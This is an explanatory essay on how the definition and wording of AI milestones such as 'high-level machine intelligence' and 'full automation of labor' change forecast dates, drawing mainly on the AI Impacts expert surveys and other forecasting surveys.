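# How the definition of an AI milestone changes the forecast date

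## What a dated AI forecast consists of

Forecasts of advanced AI, which people in the field call "timelines", give dates for events such as "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no agreed definition for AI with broadly human abilities. AI researchers, forecasting websites, research institutes and company leaders publish them, and the dates depend heavily on how the forecaster words the event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation.

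The same group of researchers gave both dates in the same season. To interpret either date, a reader needs to know five things: which event the forecaster had in mind, what counts as its arrival, how the date summarizes the forecaster's uncertainty, what the forecaster assumed, and what day they made the forecast.

### The event

A milestone is the event that a forecaster puts a date on. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that "timelines" can refer to. The word can mean the time until someone develops an AI system with particular capabilities, until AI has some impact on the physical world, or until a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. It can also mean the time until AI has taken over AI research and humans are functionally out of the loop, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. Two people who both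 answer "three years" may therefore expect very different things to happen in those years.

The first of these, a system with particular capabilities, is what most published forecasts are about, and here too the wordings differ. They do so along six dimensions:

- Share of tasks: Grace and colleagues wrote "every task", while the wording in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.
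- Physical work: Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting website, covers only systems that can assemble a model car, whereas Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave out motor skills and touch.
- The human compared with: this may be the median person paid to do the task (the 2019 survey), a well-educated individual (Hendrycks and colleagues) or the best experts in the world. A scheme from Google DeepMind, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has separate levels for the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults.
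- Cost: a machine that reads X-rays better than a radiologist at ten times the price passes the 2019 wording for that task and fails the wording of Grace and colleagues, who added "more cheaply".
- Feasibility or adoption: Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, people have to put the machines to use.
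- Who judges: Metaculus accepts a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or the majority vote of a three-person committee, whichever comes first, according to the copy of its rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market on the same question. Nobody rules on whether the milestone in a survey has arrived.

An operationalisation of an AI milestone is a wording specific enough for observers to agree on whether AI has reached it. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that a site like Metaculus uses to settle a question.

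OpenAI and Microsoft needed a working definition of AGI for their contract, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open what "most" means and who decides. The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in April 2026, on Willison's reading of the new terms, they dropped the clause. A company could make large profits without a general system, or build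 a general system that isn't profitable, so a forecaster could reasonably have given the profit and charter definitions different dates.

### What starts the clock

Two forecasters who agree on which system they mean can still date different moments in its history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three, in order: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it enters widely used products and workflows; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first moment and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

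A fourth possible moment is the public announcement. Metaculus dates a general AI system from the first public description of the system and its abilities, in a talk, paper or press release. If a company kept such a system secret for a year, the Metaculus date would be a year after the capability first existed.

Some wordings do not specify when a milestone is reached. One early definition described transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* gives an example in which the AI of 2025 would take ten years to bring about this transition and the AI of 2026 would take only one. The 2026 systems then cause the transition, but the 2025 systems were already capable of causing it, so it is unclear which year is the date of transformative AI.

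Careful readers also confuse capability with deployment. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date for all occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents to that question, too, were instructed to consider feasibility. The gap between capability and deployment is one reason published dates differ.

### Median, mode and mean

All forecasters are uncertain, so each has a probability for every year, and a single date summarizes that whole distribution. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might hold the following view of some milestone at the end of 2026.

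| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives in that year | Cumulative probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031 to 2068 | 1% each year | 90% by 2068 |
| Never | 10% | |

The right-hand column is the cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. The modal year is the most likely year, here 2027. The median date is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here during 2030. Someone who quoted the mode one month and the median the next would seem to have pushed their forecast back by three years without having changed their mind.

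Real forecasts have this lopsided shape, because a milestone can come only a little earlier than expected but much later. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, the 10th percentile was 2027, and the 90th was some time after 2050. Ord complains that if Kokotajlo said "four years", nearly everyone would hear "between three and five". According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers had already made the cruder mistake of comparing the project's old mode with a newer median and reporting the difference as a delay.

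Surveys usually collect only a few points on each respondent's probability distribution. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes the median answers as 2022, 2040 and 2075, any of which could be reported as the forecast date. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with a long late tail) to them, and averaged the curves. Their 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, so it may not be a year that any respondent gave.

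The mean, or expected date, doesn't work for a forecast that gives any probability to "never", as the forum post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains. To compute a mean, one multiplies each date by its probability and adds up the results. "Never" has no date, and if one treats it as infinitely late, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it makes the mean infinite. The usual fix is a conditional mean, which counts only the futures in which the milestone arrives. For the forecaster in the table, that gives about 2037, seven years after the median and ten after the mode. The conditional mean is also very sensitive to the far tail. If the 38% probability that falls after 2030 were spread out at half a percentage point a year until 2106, the conditional mean would move to about 2045, while the mode and the median would stay the same.

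Medians are more robust, which is probably why the main surveys and forecasting sites use them, but they don't always exist either. A forecaster who sees a 60% chance that a milestone will never arrive has no median date for it.

### Assumptions and the day of the forecast

Many forecasts hold only if something else is true. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task, they assumed that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Mowshowitz, commenting on that forecast, points out that collective action by the laboratories or governments would make the dates later.

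An assumption of this kind can change the forecast date considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The median date assuming no slowdown falls before the end of 2027, but the unconditional median falls after it, so a reader who drops the words "assuming no slowdown" will report a median that is too early.

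*If you're forecasting AI progress* lists further things that anyone collecting forecasts should pin down: whether the forecaster sets aside catastrophes that might come first, whether the question is about the event happening or only being feasible, and whether the date is the forecaster's own impression or also gives weight to others' views. The last distinction can move a date by more than a year. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the automation of coding about a year and a half later than the group's own model did with Lifland's settings.

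A forecast also needs the date on which it was made. "Two years away" is meaningless without it, and even a forecast that names a calendar year goes stale. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that before 2029 there would be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it likely to arrive during 2027. The largest single reason for the change was one outside assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, and the definition of the milestone played no part. Isolating the effect of a definition therefore requires comparing forecasts made at about the same time, preferably by the same people.

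### The rule of order

If reaching milestone A guarantees that milestone B has been reached, B cannot come later than A, whatever one believes about AI. This is true, for example, if A is "machines can do every task" and B is "machines can do 90% of tasks", with the wording otherwise the same. By any given date, B has happened in every future in which A has, and possibly in others, so the cumulative probability of B is at least as high as that of A. B's median date is therefore no later than A's, and the same holds for the 10% point, the 90% point and any other.

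Two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a paper about how often people's intuitive judgments break this rule, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability.

The rule covers medians and other points on the cumulative curve, but not modes. Suppose B has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and 25% in 2028, while A has 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. If the yearly chances then decline for both and B's cumulative probability stays above A's, B's most likely year is 2028 and A's is 2027, even though B is never behind A. The rule can also fail for conditional means, which average only over futures in which the milestone arrives. Suppose that in half of all futures progress is fast and both milestones arrive in 2030, and that in the other half B arrives in 2060 and A never does.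 The conditional mean is 2030 for A and 2045 for B, so the harder milestone appears to come first.

Two milestones have no fixed order if each is harder than the other in some respect. An AI that beats the best experts at all desk work might fail Metaculus's test of assembling a model car, and a system that passes all of Metaculus's tests might fall well short of the best experts, so a forecaster may put either first. Logic alone determines the order of very few of the six events on Mowshowitz's list. If everyone is dead, the point of no return has passed, so the median date for the point of no return can't be the later of the two. Mowshowitz also expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that beats people at nearly everything, because it could build better AIs. That is a prediction about causes, which a forecaster can reject without contradiction.

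Grace and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to their own two dates. They argued that an occupation is a complex task, is composed of tasks, or is closely connected with one of these. Machines that can do every task should therefore already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. If they can already do every occupation, the 50% date for occupations can be no later than 2047, the 50% date for tasks. The researchers they surveyed put it 69 years later.

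## All tasks or all occupations: one survey, two dates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have released them. The latest available dates are therefore 2047 and 2116, from the 2023 survey, which came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. After three years of fast progress, these dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. They are still unusually good evidence of how wording affects forecasts, because AI Impacts randomly chose which milestone each respondent would date.

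### The two wordings

About seven in ten respondents forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which AI Impacts defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The rest forecast the arrival of "full automation of labor" (FAOL), defined as the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

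For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues in 2022. It offered them $50 and described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about AI risk. About 15% took part, giving 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have similar views on average, and a large gap between their answers should come from the questions.

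The table gives the dates that Grace and colleagues report for the three published surveys.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The journal article gives two dates for FAOL from the 2016 survey, 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. With either date, the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations are more than 60 years apart.

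### Why the order is backwards

AI Impacts seems to have regarded each occupation as a kind of task when it wrote the FAOL definition, in which "the task" that machines carry out is the occupation itself. So if anything, HLMI should come later than FAOL, because it also covers tasks that are not part of any job.

Nobody answered both questions, so no respondent need have contradicted themselves, but the averaged forecasts are still inconsistent. If every researcher believed that FAOL could not come after HLMI, each would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by any given year. The average probability for FAOL would then also be at least as high, and would reach 50% no later than the average for HLMI. Two large random groups should reproduce that order, apart from sampling error, but three consecutive surveys found the opposite. Many respondents must therefore have understood the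 milestones differently from the way AI Impacts intended, or would have contradicted themselves if asked for both dates.

The order of the two dates is more certain than the gap between them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and combining the curves both involve judgment, which matters most for distant dates. The 2116 date for FAOL was 93 years ahead, but half the FAOL respondents gave probabilities for ten, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Grace and colleagues also recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the kind of curve they used always reaches 100% eventually, even for someone who thinks the milestone may be impossible. The 10% dates don't have this problem because they fall within the range of years that respondents considered,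 and at 10% FAOL still comes ten years after HLMI.

FAOL answers are also noisier than HLMI answers. In 2023, forecasts from the two conferences that AI Impacts had surveyed before differed from those at the newly added venues by about a quarter of a year on HLMI and by more than six years on FAOL. Among respondents who answered by naming years, the confidence interval for the change between 2022 and 2023 ran from 8 to 17 years for HLMI and from 13 to 62 years for FAOL. The difference between a 69-year gap and a 104-year gap therefore deserves little weight.

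Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. If the two wordings describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused only by how a question is worded. They allow that respondents may have seen the events as less closely connected, and they list other differences between the two sets of questions. The preprint includes two more suggestions, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or read FAOL as requiring that people actually adopt the machines. The journal version omits both suggestions. The published results allow at least a rough test of each explanation.

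### Narrow tasks and whole jobs

The word "task" can suggest work that somebody else has specified and that has a clear end. A job also involves working out what needs doing, coping with vague instructions and answering for the result. A respondent who reads the words this way might expect machines to be able to do every task long before they could hold every job.

The survey's results for AI research itself support this reading. The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, and each respondent dated four of them. In one task, an AI system gets a one-sentence research question in machine learning, runs a study and writes a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no more human input. Respondents put the 50% date for this before HLMI. They put the 50% date for automating the occupation "AI researcher" much later, after HLMI and after every one of the 39 tasks. The respondents were AI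 researchers themselves, so they knew what the job involves.

Part of that difference arises because tasks and occupations had to meet different standards. A task counted if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year, and the paper only had to be good enough for acceptance. An occupation counts only when machines do it better and more cheaply than people. But HLMI applies that same demanding standard to every task, and respondents still dated it earlier than the automation of AI researchers or surgeons. Because each of those is a single occupation, the reversal doesn't depend on the word "all" in "all occupations".

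The idea that "task" meant mental work only does much worse. If respondents were postponing FAOL because robots are clumsy, the manual jobs should be the late ones. Truck driver and retail salesperson, however, both came out earlier than HLMI, and the latest of the four occupations that the survey named was AI researcher, a desk job. AI Impacts also asked the FAOL group to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard categories:

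| Category of occupation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Surgeons belong to the healthcare group, and some scientists work with their hands, but no category of building, repair or farm work made the top five. The change between 2022 and 2023 is consistent with this. Among respondents who answered by naming years, the date for AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier and the date for the last occupation about 32 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved, so FAOL moved with the difficult intellectual jobs. Some respondents may still have left physical work out of HLMI, but that can't explain why respondents thought AI researchers would be so hard to replace.

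A narrow reading of "task" probably doesn't fully explain the gap either. Another part of the survey asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and estimate how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions two years and 30 years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%. The typical respondent therefore thought it more likely than not that machines would exceed the quality FAOL requires within 30 years of HLMI, yet the 50% date for FAOL is 69 years after the one for HLMI. The figures don't strictly conflict, because the 69 years is a distance between two averaged curves, and FAOL also requires machines to be cheaper. But 69 years is still a surprisingly long time for machines to get from every task to every job if the same people expect such rapid improvement in between. Grace and colleagues describe the question about the years after HLMI as covering "all professions"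 in their text and "all tasks" in a chart caption, so even the survey's designers treat the two as interchangeable.

### Looking for the hardest job first

The two groups also answered different questions beforehand. Respondents asked about FAOL first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automatable. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it, before giving a date for FAOL. A respondent who had just given 2120 for that occupation could hardly give 2060 for all occupations.

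The HLMI group seems not to have had a comparable prompt to look for the hardest task. Someone who reads "every task" without such a prompt may picture a broad range of ordinary tasks and estimate when machines will be good at those, without considering the hardest tasks, which determine the date. On this account, FAOL respondents gave later dates because they had thought harder about what "all" includes, and the HLMI date is less considered. One of the 39 tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, even has a later date than HLMI, which includes that task.

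The 39 sample tasks could also have made "every task" sound easier than it is. Respondents expected all but six of the tasks to be feasible within ten years. But if each respondent dated four tasks and each task received about 250 estimates, about 2,400 people answered these questions. That is nearly the whole sample, so it includes both groups. The sample tasks could have produced the gap only if they came before the main question for HLMI respondents and after it for the others, or if they affected the two groups differently.

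Respondents gave dates for surgeons and AI researchers before they had to name a last occupation, and those dates were already later than the HLMI date. Having to think of a last occupation therefore can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain the part between the AI researcher date and 2116.

FAOL may also bring to mind, more vividly than HLMI does, that machines would be able to do the jobs of chief executives and generals. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool might resist that idea and give a later date. If this were common, management would probably top the list of occupations expected to be automated last. It came fourth, with about half as many answers as computing and mathematics.

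### The clause about disruption

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. FAOL respondents could allow for wars, pandemics or a collapse in research, any of which would make their dates later. This difference could help explain why the FAOL dates are later, but it is implausible that it accounts for such a large gap.

This explanation requires respondents to have thought a major disruption was likely. They gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving by 2037. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about a 30% chance by 2037 if the probability rises evenly in between. If the two milestones are the same event, and a major disruption would prevent it from happening by 2037, respondents would have to expect a two-in-three chance of such a disruption within 14 years of the survey to bring 30% down to 10%. The required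 chance is higher still if the HLMI curve rises faster at first, as such curves usually do.

It is hard to believe that researchers thought this. The survey didn't ask about wars or pandemics, but the median respondent gave advanced AI about a 5% chance of ever causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The explanation also requires respondents to have noticed that a sentence was missing from a question, though they had seen only one version of it. Some FAOL respondents may have allowed for disruption, which could account for a few years of the gap.

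### Feasibility read as adoption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines do the work. Respondents who remembered the label better than the instruction could have forecast when employers would have replaced every worker. That could happen long after the machines exist, because of laws, habits, the cost of switching and customers' preferences.

Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in RAND's 2026 report when they described FAOL as requiring economic deployment. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the text. The human team then checked it, and each co-author went through every reference, but the mistake remained. If the phrase misled readers who had time to look it up, it could easily have misled researchers filling in a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

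AI Impacts did not ask respondents how long the economy would take to absorb machines that can do everything. Someone who reads 2047 as the date for capability and 2116 as the date for deployment will wrongly conclude that AI researchers expect this to take about 70 years, a forecast that would reassure a government worried about mass unemployment. If respondents followed the instruction, neither date measures adoption. If they ignored it for FAOL, the 69-year gap combines an adoption delay with the effects of every other difference between the questions, and no one can say how much of it is delay. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the definition and treat framing effects as a separate matter that moves dates by ten to 15 years, but on the survey's evidence, the gap could be mostly a framing effect.

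Respondents may have made the same mistake, but the data are evidence against its simplest version, in which everyone added a fixed delay for adoption. A fixed delay would move the 10% date and the 50% date by the same number of years, but in 2023 the gap was ten years at the 10% point and 69 at the 50% point. The FAOL curve looks more like the HLMI curve stretched by a roughly constant factor. Counting from the survey, FAOL was 14 years away at the 10% point and HLMI four, a ratio of 3.5. At the 50% point FAOL was 93 years away and HLMI 24, a ratio of 3.9. The ratios for 2022 are 4.0 and 3.7. An adoption delay that is very uncertain, or that is short if AI progresses fast and long if it progresses slowly, could produce this pattern. So could a general tendency to imagine FAOL as several times harder than HLMI.

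The stretching also affects comparisons between surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI came forward by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the size of the shift varies substantially with the definition. But the remaining wait shrank by a little over a third for both milestones, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL. Whatever changed researchers' minds that year, when ChatGPT launched, affected both forecasts about equally in relative terms.

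The early dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople are some further evidence against the adoption reading. The same respondents gave these dates under the same instruction, and if they had been thinking about adoption, one might expect later dates that allowed for slow regulators and reluctant shops. They may still have thought about feasibility for single occupations and switched to adoption when they read the phrase "full automation". The published tables don't show whether they did.

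### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also split respondents at random in a second way, and this time the event was clearly the same for both halves. Half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the milestone would have arrived by each. For HLMI the last date was 40 years ahead because of an early mistake, which AI Impacts kept so that the surveys would stay comparable. Each respondent had the same format throughout the survey.

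In 2023, the people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040, 17 years away. The people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it in 2057, 34 years away. Both groups came from the same population and answered in the same season, using the same definition. Giving probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, with a difference of about 20 years for HLMI. Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers.

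Why this happens is uncertain. Someone asked for the year that corresponds to "50%" may simply give the year in which they expect the milestone to happen. Someone asked for the chance that machines will do everything within ten years may start from the thought that this is unlikely, choose a low number, and then raise it too little for later years. In either case, the person isn't consulting a complete probability curve, so the fitted curve makes their answers look more precise than they were.

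The well-known 2047 date for HLMI pools the two formats, which gave 2040 in one half of the sample and 2057 in the other. Someone who wanted an earlier or later date could report only one half's result and truthfully describe it as the view of more than 800 AI researchers.

The question format cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts divided both groups evenly between the two formats. For comparison, changing only the format can double the predicted wait for HLMI, while switching from tasks to occupations multiplied it by almost four. That would be a large framing effect even for this survey, which makes it more likely that respondents had partly different events in mind.

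### How to separate the explanations

The evidence so far favours explaining the gap by a narrow reading of "task" and by the series of questions that led FAOL respondents to think about the hardest job. The adoption reading is still possible. The disruption clause and the exclusion of physical work can explain only a small part of the gap. The survey data are not enough to divide the 69 years further among these explanations, because the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once and no group of respondents saw a question that combined features of both.

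An experiment could test mixtures of the two questions. One group would get the original HLMI question, and each of four others would get it with one change: "every occupation" in place of "every task", no disruption clause, the occupation questions asked first, or the label "full automation of labor" attached to the unchanged HLMI definition. Whichever change moved the date most would be the main cause. If the label alone made the date much later, that would strongly support the adoption reading. If only the preceding questions did so, the HLMI group had probably not been thinking about the hardest tasks. The 2023 survey had almost 2,500 usable answers to the two questions, enough for five groups of about 500, while the FAOL group in 2022 had only 202 people. Groups of 500 would be too small to measure a difference of a few years in something as noisy as FAOL, but large enough to detect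 one of several decades.

The changes might also interact. For example, the occupation questions might matter only when the final question is about occupations. Testing for this requires a separate version for each combination of changes. Three changes, each present or absent, make eight versions, with about 300 people for each.

It would also help to ask the same people both questions, in random order. Their first answers would repeat the existing comparison, and their second answers would show how they respond when faced with the conflict. Someone who gives 2047 for every task and then has to date every occupation may realise that the second date can't be later, and change one of the two. Someone who keeps FAOL decades later can explain why, which is evidence that three surveys have failed to collect. AI Impacts already tests draft questions by having people talk aloud as they answer, so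 it would only need to add a question about the difference.

Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so one explanation for the gap between the all-tasks and all-occupations dates can be checked without a new survey. Just before dating full automation, each FAOL respondent dated the automation of an occupation they expected to be among the last. If most gave the same years for both, their FAOL date was the date for the hardest job they could think of, and the gap depends largely on whether a question leads people to think of such a job.

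AI Impacts has had a good reason not to change its questions, since identical wording lets it measure changes in opinion from one survey to the next. But it could try new wordings for HLMI and FAOL on a minority of the sample and keep the old ones for the rest. It did something similar in 2023, when half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example and the other half saw the original list. The answers did not differ detectably, so it pooled them.

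## Surveys that used one name for different milestones

Most expert forecasts come from separate surveys by different teams, and several teams have called their milestone HLMI while defining it differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) say they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for their survey of 2012 and 2013. They wanted to avoid "human-level", which they thought was vague and likely to put people off, and terms like "artificial general intelligence" that would tie the questionnaire to one camp. AI Impacts later used the same initials for its far more demanding "every task" milestone, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the H to mean "human-level".

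*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a more recent survey that asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project asked the public to forecast AI progress during 2025 and to give the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Their definition of HLMI covers "every cognitive task", so it leaves out physical work. The median answer was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

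### Four surveys side by side

The table also includes Toby Walsh's survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, which reused Müller and Bostrom's definition.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What HLMI meant | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 of 549 people invited: attendees of conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and highly cited AI authors | 2012 to 2013 | Machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2040 (median answer); 2040 to 2050 across the four groups |
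| Walsh | 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers, 548 readers of a news site | January to February 2017 | As above | 2061 for AI researchers, 2065 for robotics researchers, 2039 for readers (median answers) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 289 authors from two machine-learning conferences | September 2019 to March 2020 | Machines able to do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant", each "better than the median human paid to do that task" | 2060 (where the combined curve reaches 50%) |
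| Binksmith and colleagues | Up to 421 volunteers, mostly followers of AI Digest | November 2024 to January 2025 | Machines that can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2030 (median answer) |

Some of these wordings could describe more than one milestone. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most human professions" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have. A few common jobs employ a large share of workers, so machines could match most workers while most professions were still beyond them. "A typical human" is also unclear. Typical people cannot perform surgery, so on a literal reading a machine would need very little skill to match them at it. One invited expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was, though they eventually answered.

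The forecast date is 30 years earlier in the survey for 2025 than in the 2019 survey. The table doesn't show how much of that change is due to the wording, because it has only one survey for each combination of wording, year and respondents. "Cognitive" made the milestone easier, while "every" and "more cheaply" made it harder. AI also progressed rapidly in the five years between the surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The respondents changed as well, from published researchers to people who chose to take part in a forecasting exercise. According to the research group Epoch AI, 73% of these volunteers said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less.

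Walsh's results show how much a forecast can depend on who is asked. The three groups answered the same question within the same three weeks, and the AI researchers' date was 22 years later than the news readers'. The readers found the survey through an article about an AI program that beat leading poker players, which may have made them more optimistic than the general public.

Walsh's AI researchers also gave the same date, 2061, as the researchers whom AI Impacts had surveyed the year before. Yet the AI Impacts milestone is much harder, because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while Walsh's requires them only to do most professions as well as a typical human. If both groups had held the same views and read the definitions carefully, the AI Impacts date should have been later. Either the groups held different views, or many respondents answered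 a general question about "human-level AI" without paying much attention to the definition.

### When the date stays the same and the definition changes

Zhang and colleagues compared their results with the AI Impacts survey of 2016. They recalculated the 2016 date with their own method of combining forecasts, which moved it from 2061 to 2058. Their new respondents gave 2060, and they concluded that researchers' expectations had been stable.

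But the two dates are for different milestones. The 2019 definition covers more than 90% of tasks instead of all of them, and it has no cost condition. Anyone who expects this easier milestone in 2060 should expect the harder one in 2060 or later, so expectations may have moved later by more than the two-year difference between the dates.

Zhang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. In 2016 respondents predicted when each milestone would be feasible, whereas in 2019 they predicted when someone would achieve it and make it public, which cannot happen sooner. An earlier date in 2019 therefore had to reflect a real change of opinion, while a later one could have come from the new wording. For HLMI, the new definition was easier to meet, so opinion could have shifted towards later dates even if the forecast date stayed the same.

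Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence of such a shift when they put the original AI Impacts wording to 49 people who had also answered in 2016. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, which is 16 years later than the date newly contacted researchers gave for the easier milestone. The group was too small for the 14-year change to be statistically significant, and its members were not randomly chosen. But in 2016, when everyone answered the same question, the group's date was only four years later than the full sample's, so the wording plausibly explains part of the 16-year gap.

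### The same people and several shares of human tasks

The effect of a definition is easier to see when the same people forecast dates for several milestones. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, which 164 of them completed. Respondents estimated when AI systems would be able to do a given share of human tasks at least as well as a typical human. The questionnaire defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and did not use "AGI", "HLMI" or any similar label.

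Respondents estimated when a collection of AI systems, each of which could be specialised, would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks. For 90% and 99%, they also estimated when a single "broadly capable" system could do all those tasks itself. The table gives the median answers, in years from 2018.

| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Calendar year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
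| 50% of tasks, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 2028 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 2043 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 2050 or 2051 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 | 2068 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 2068 |

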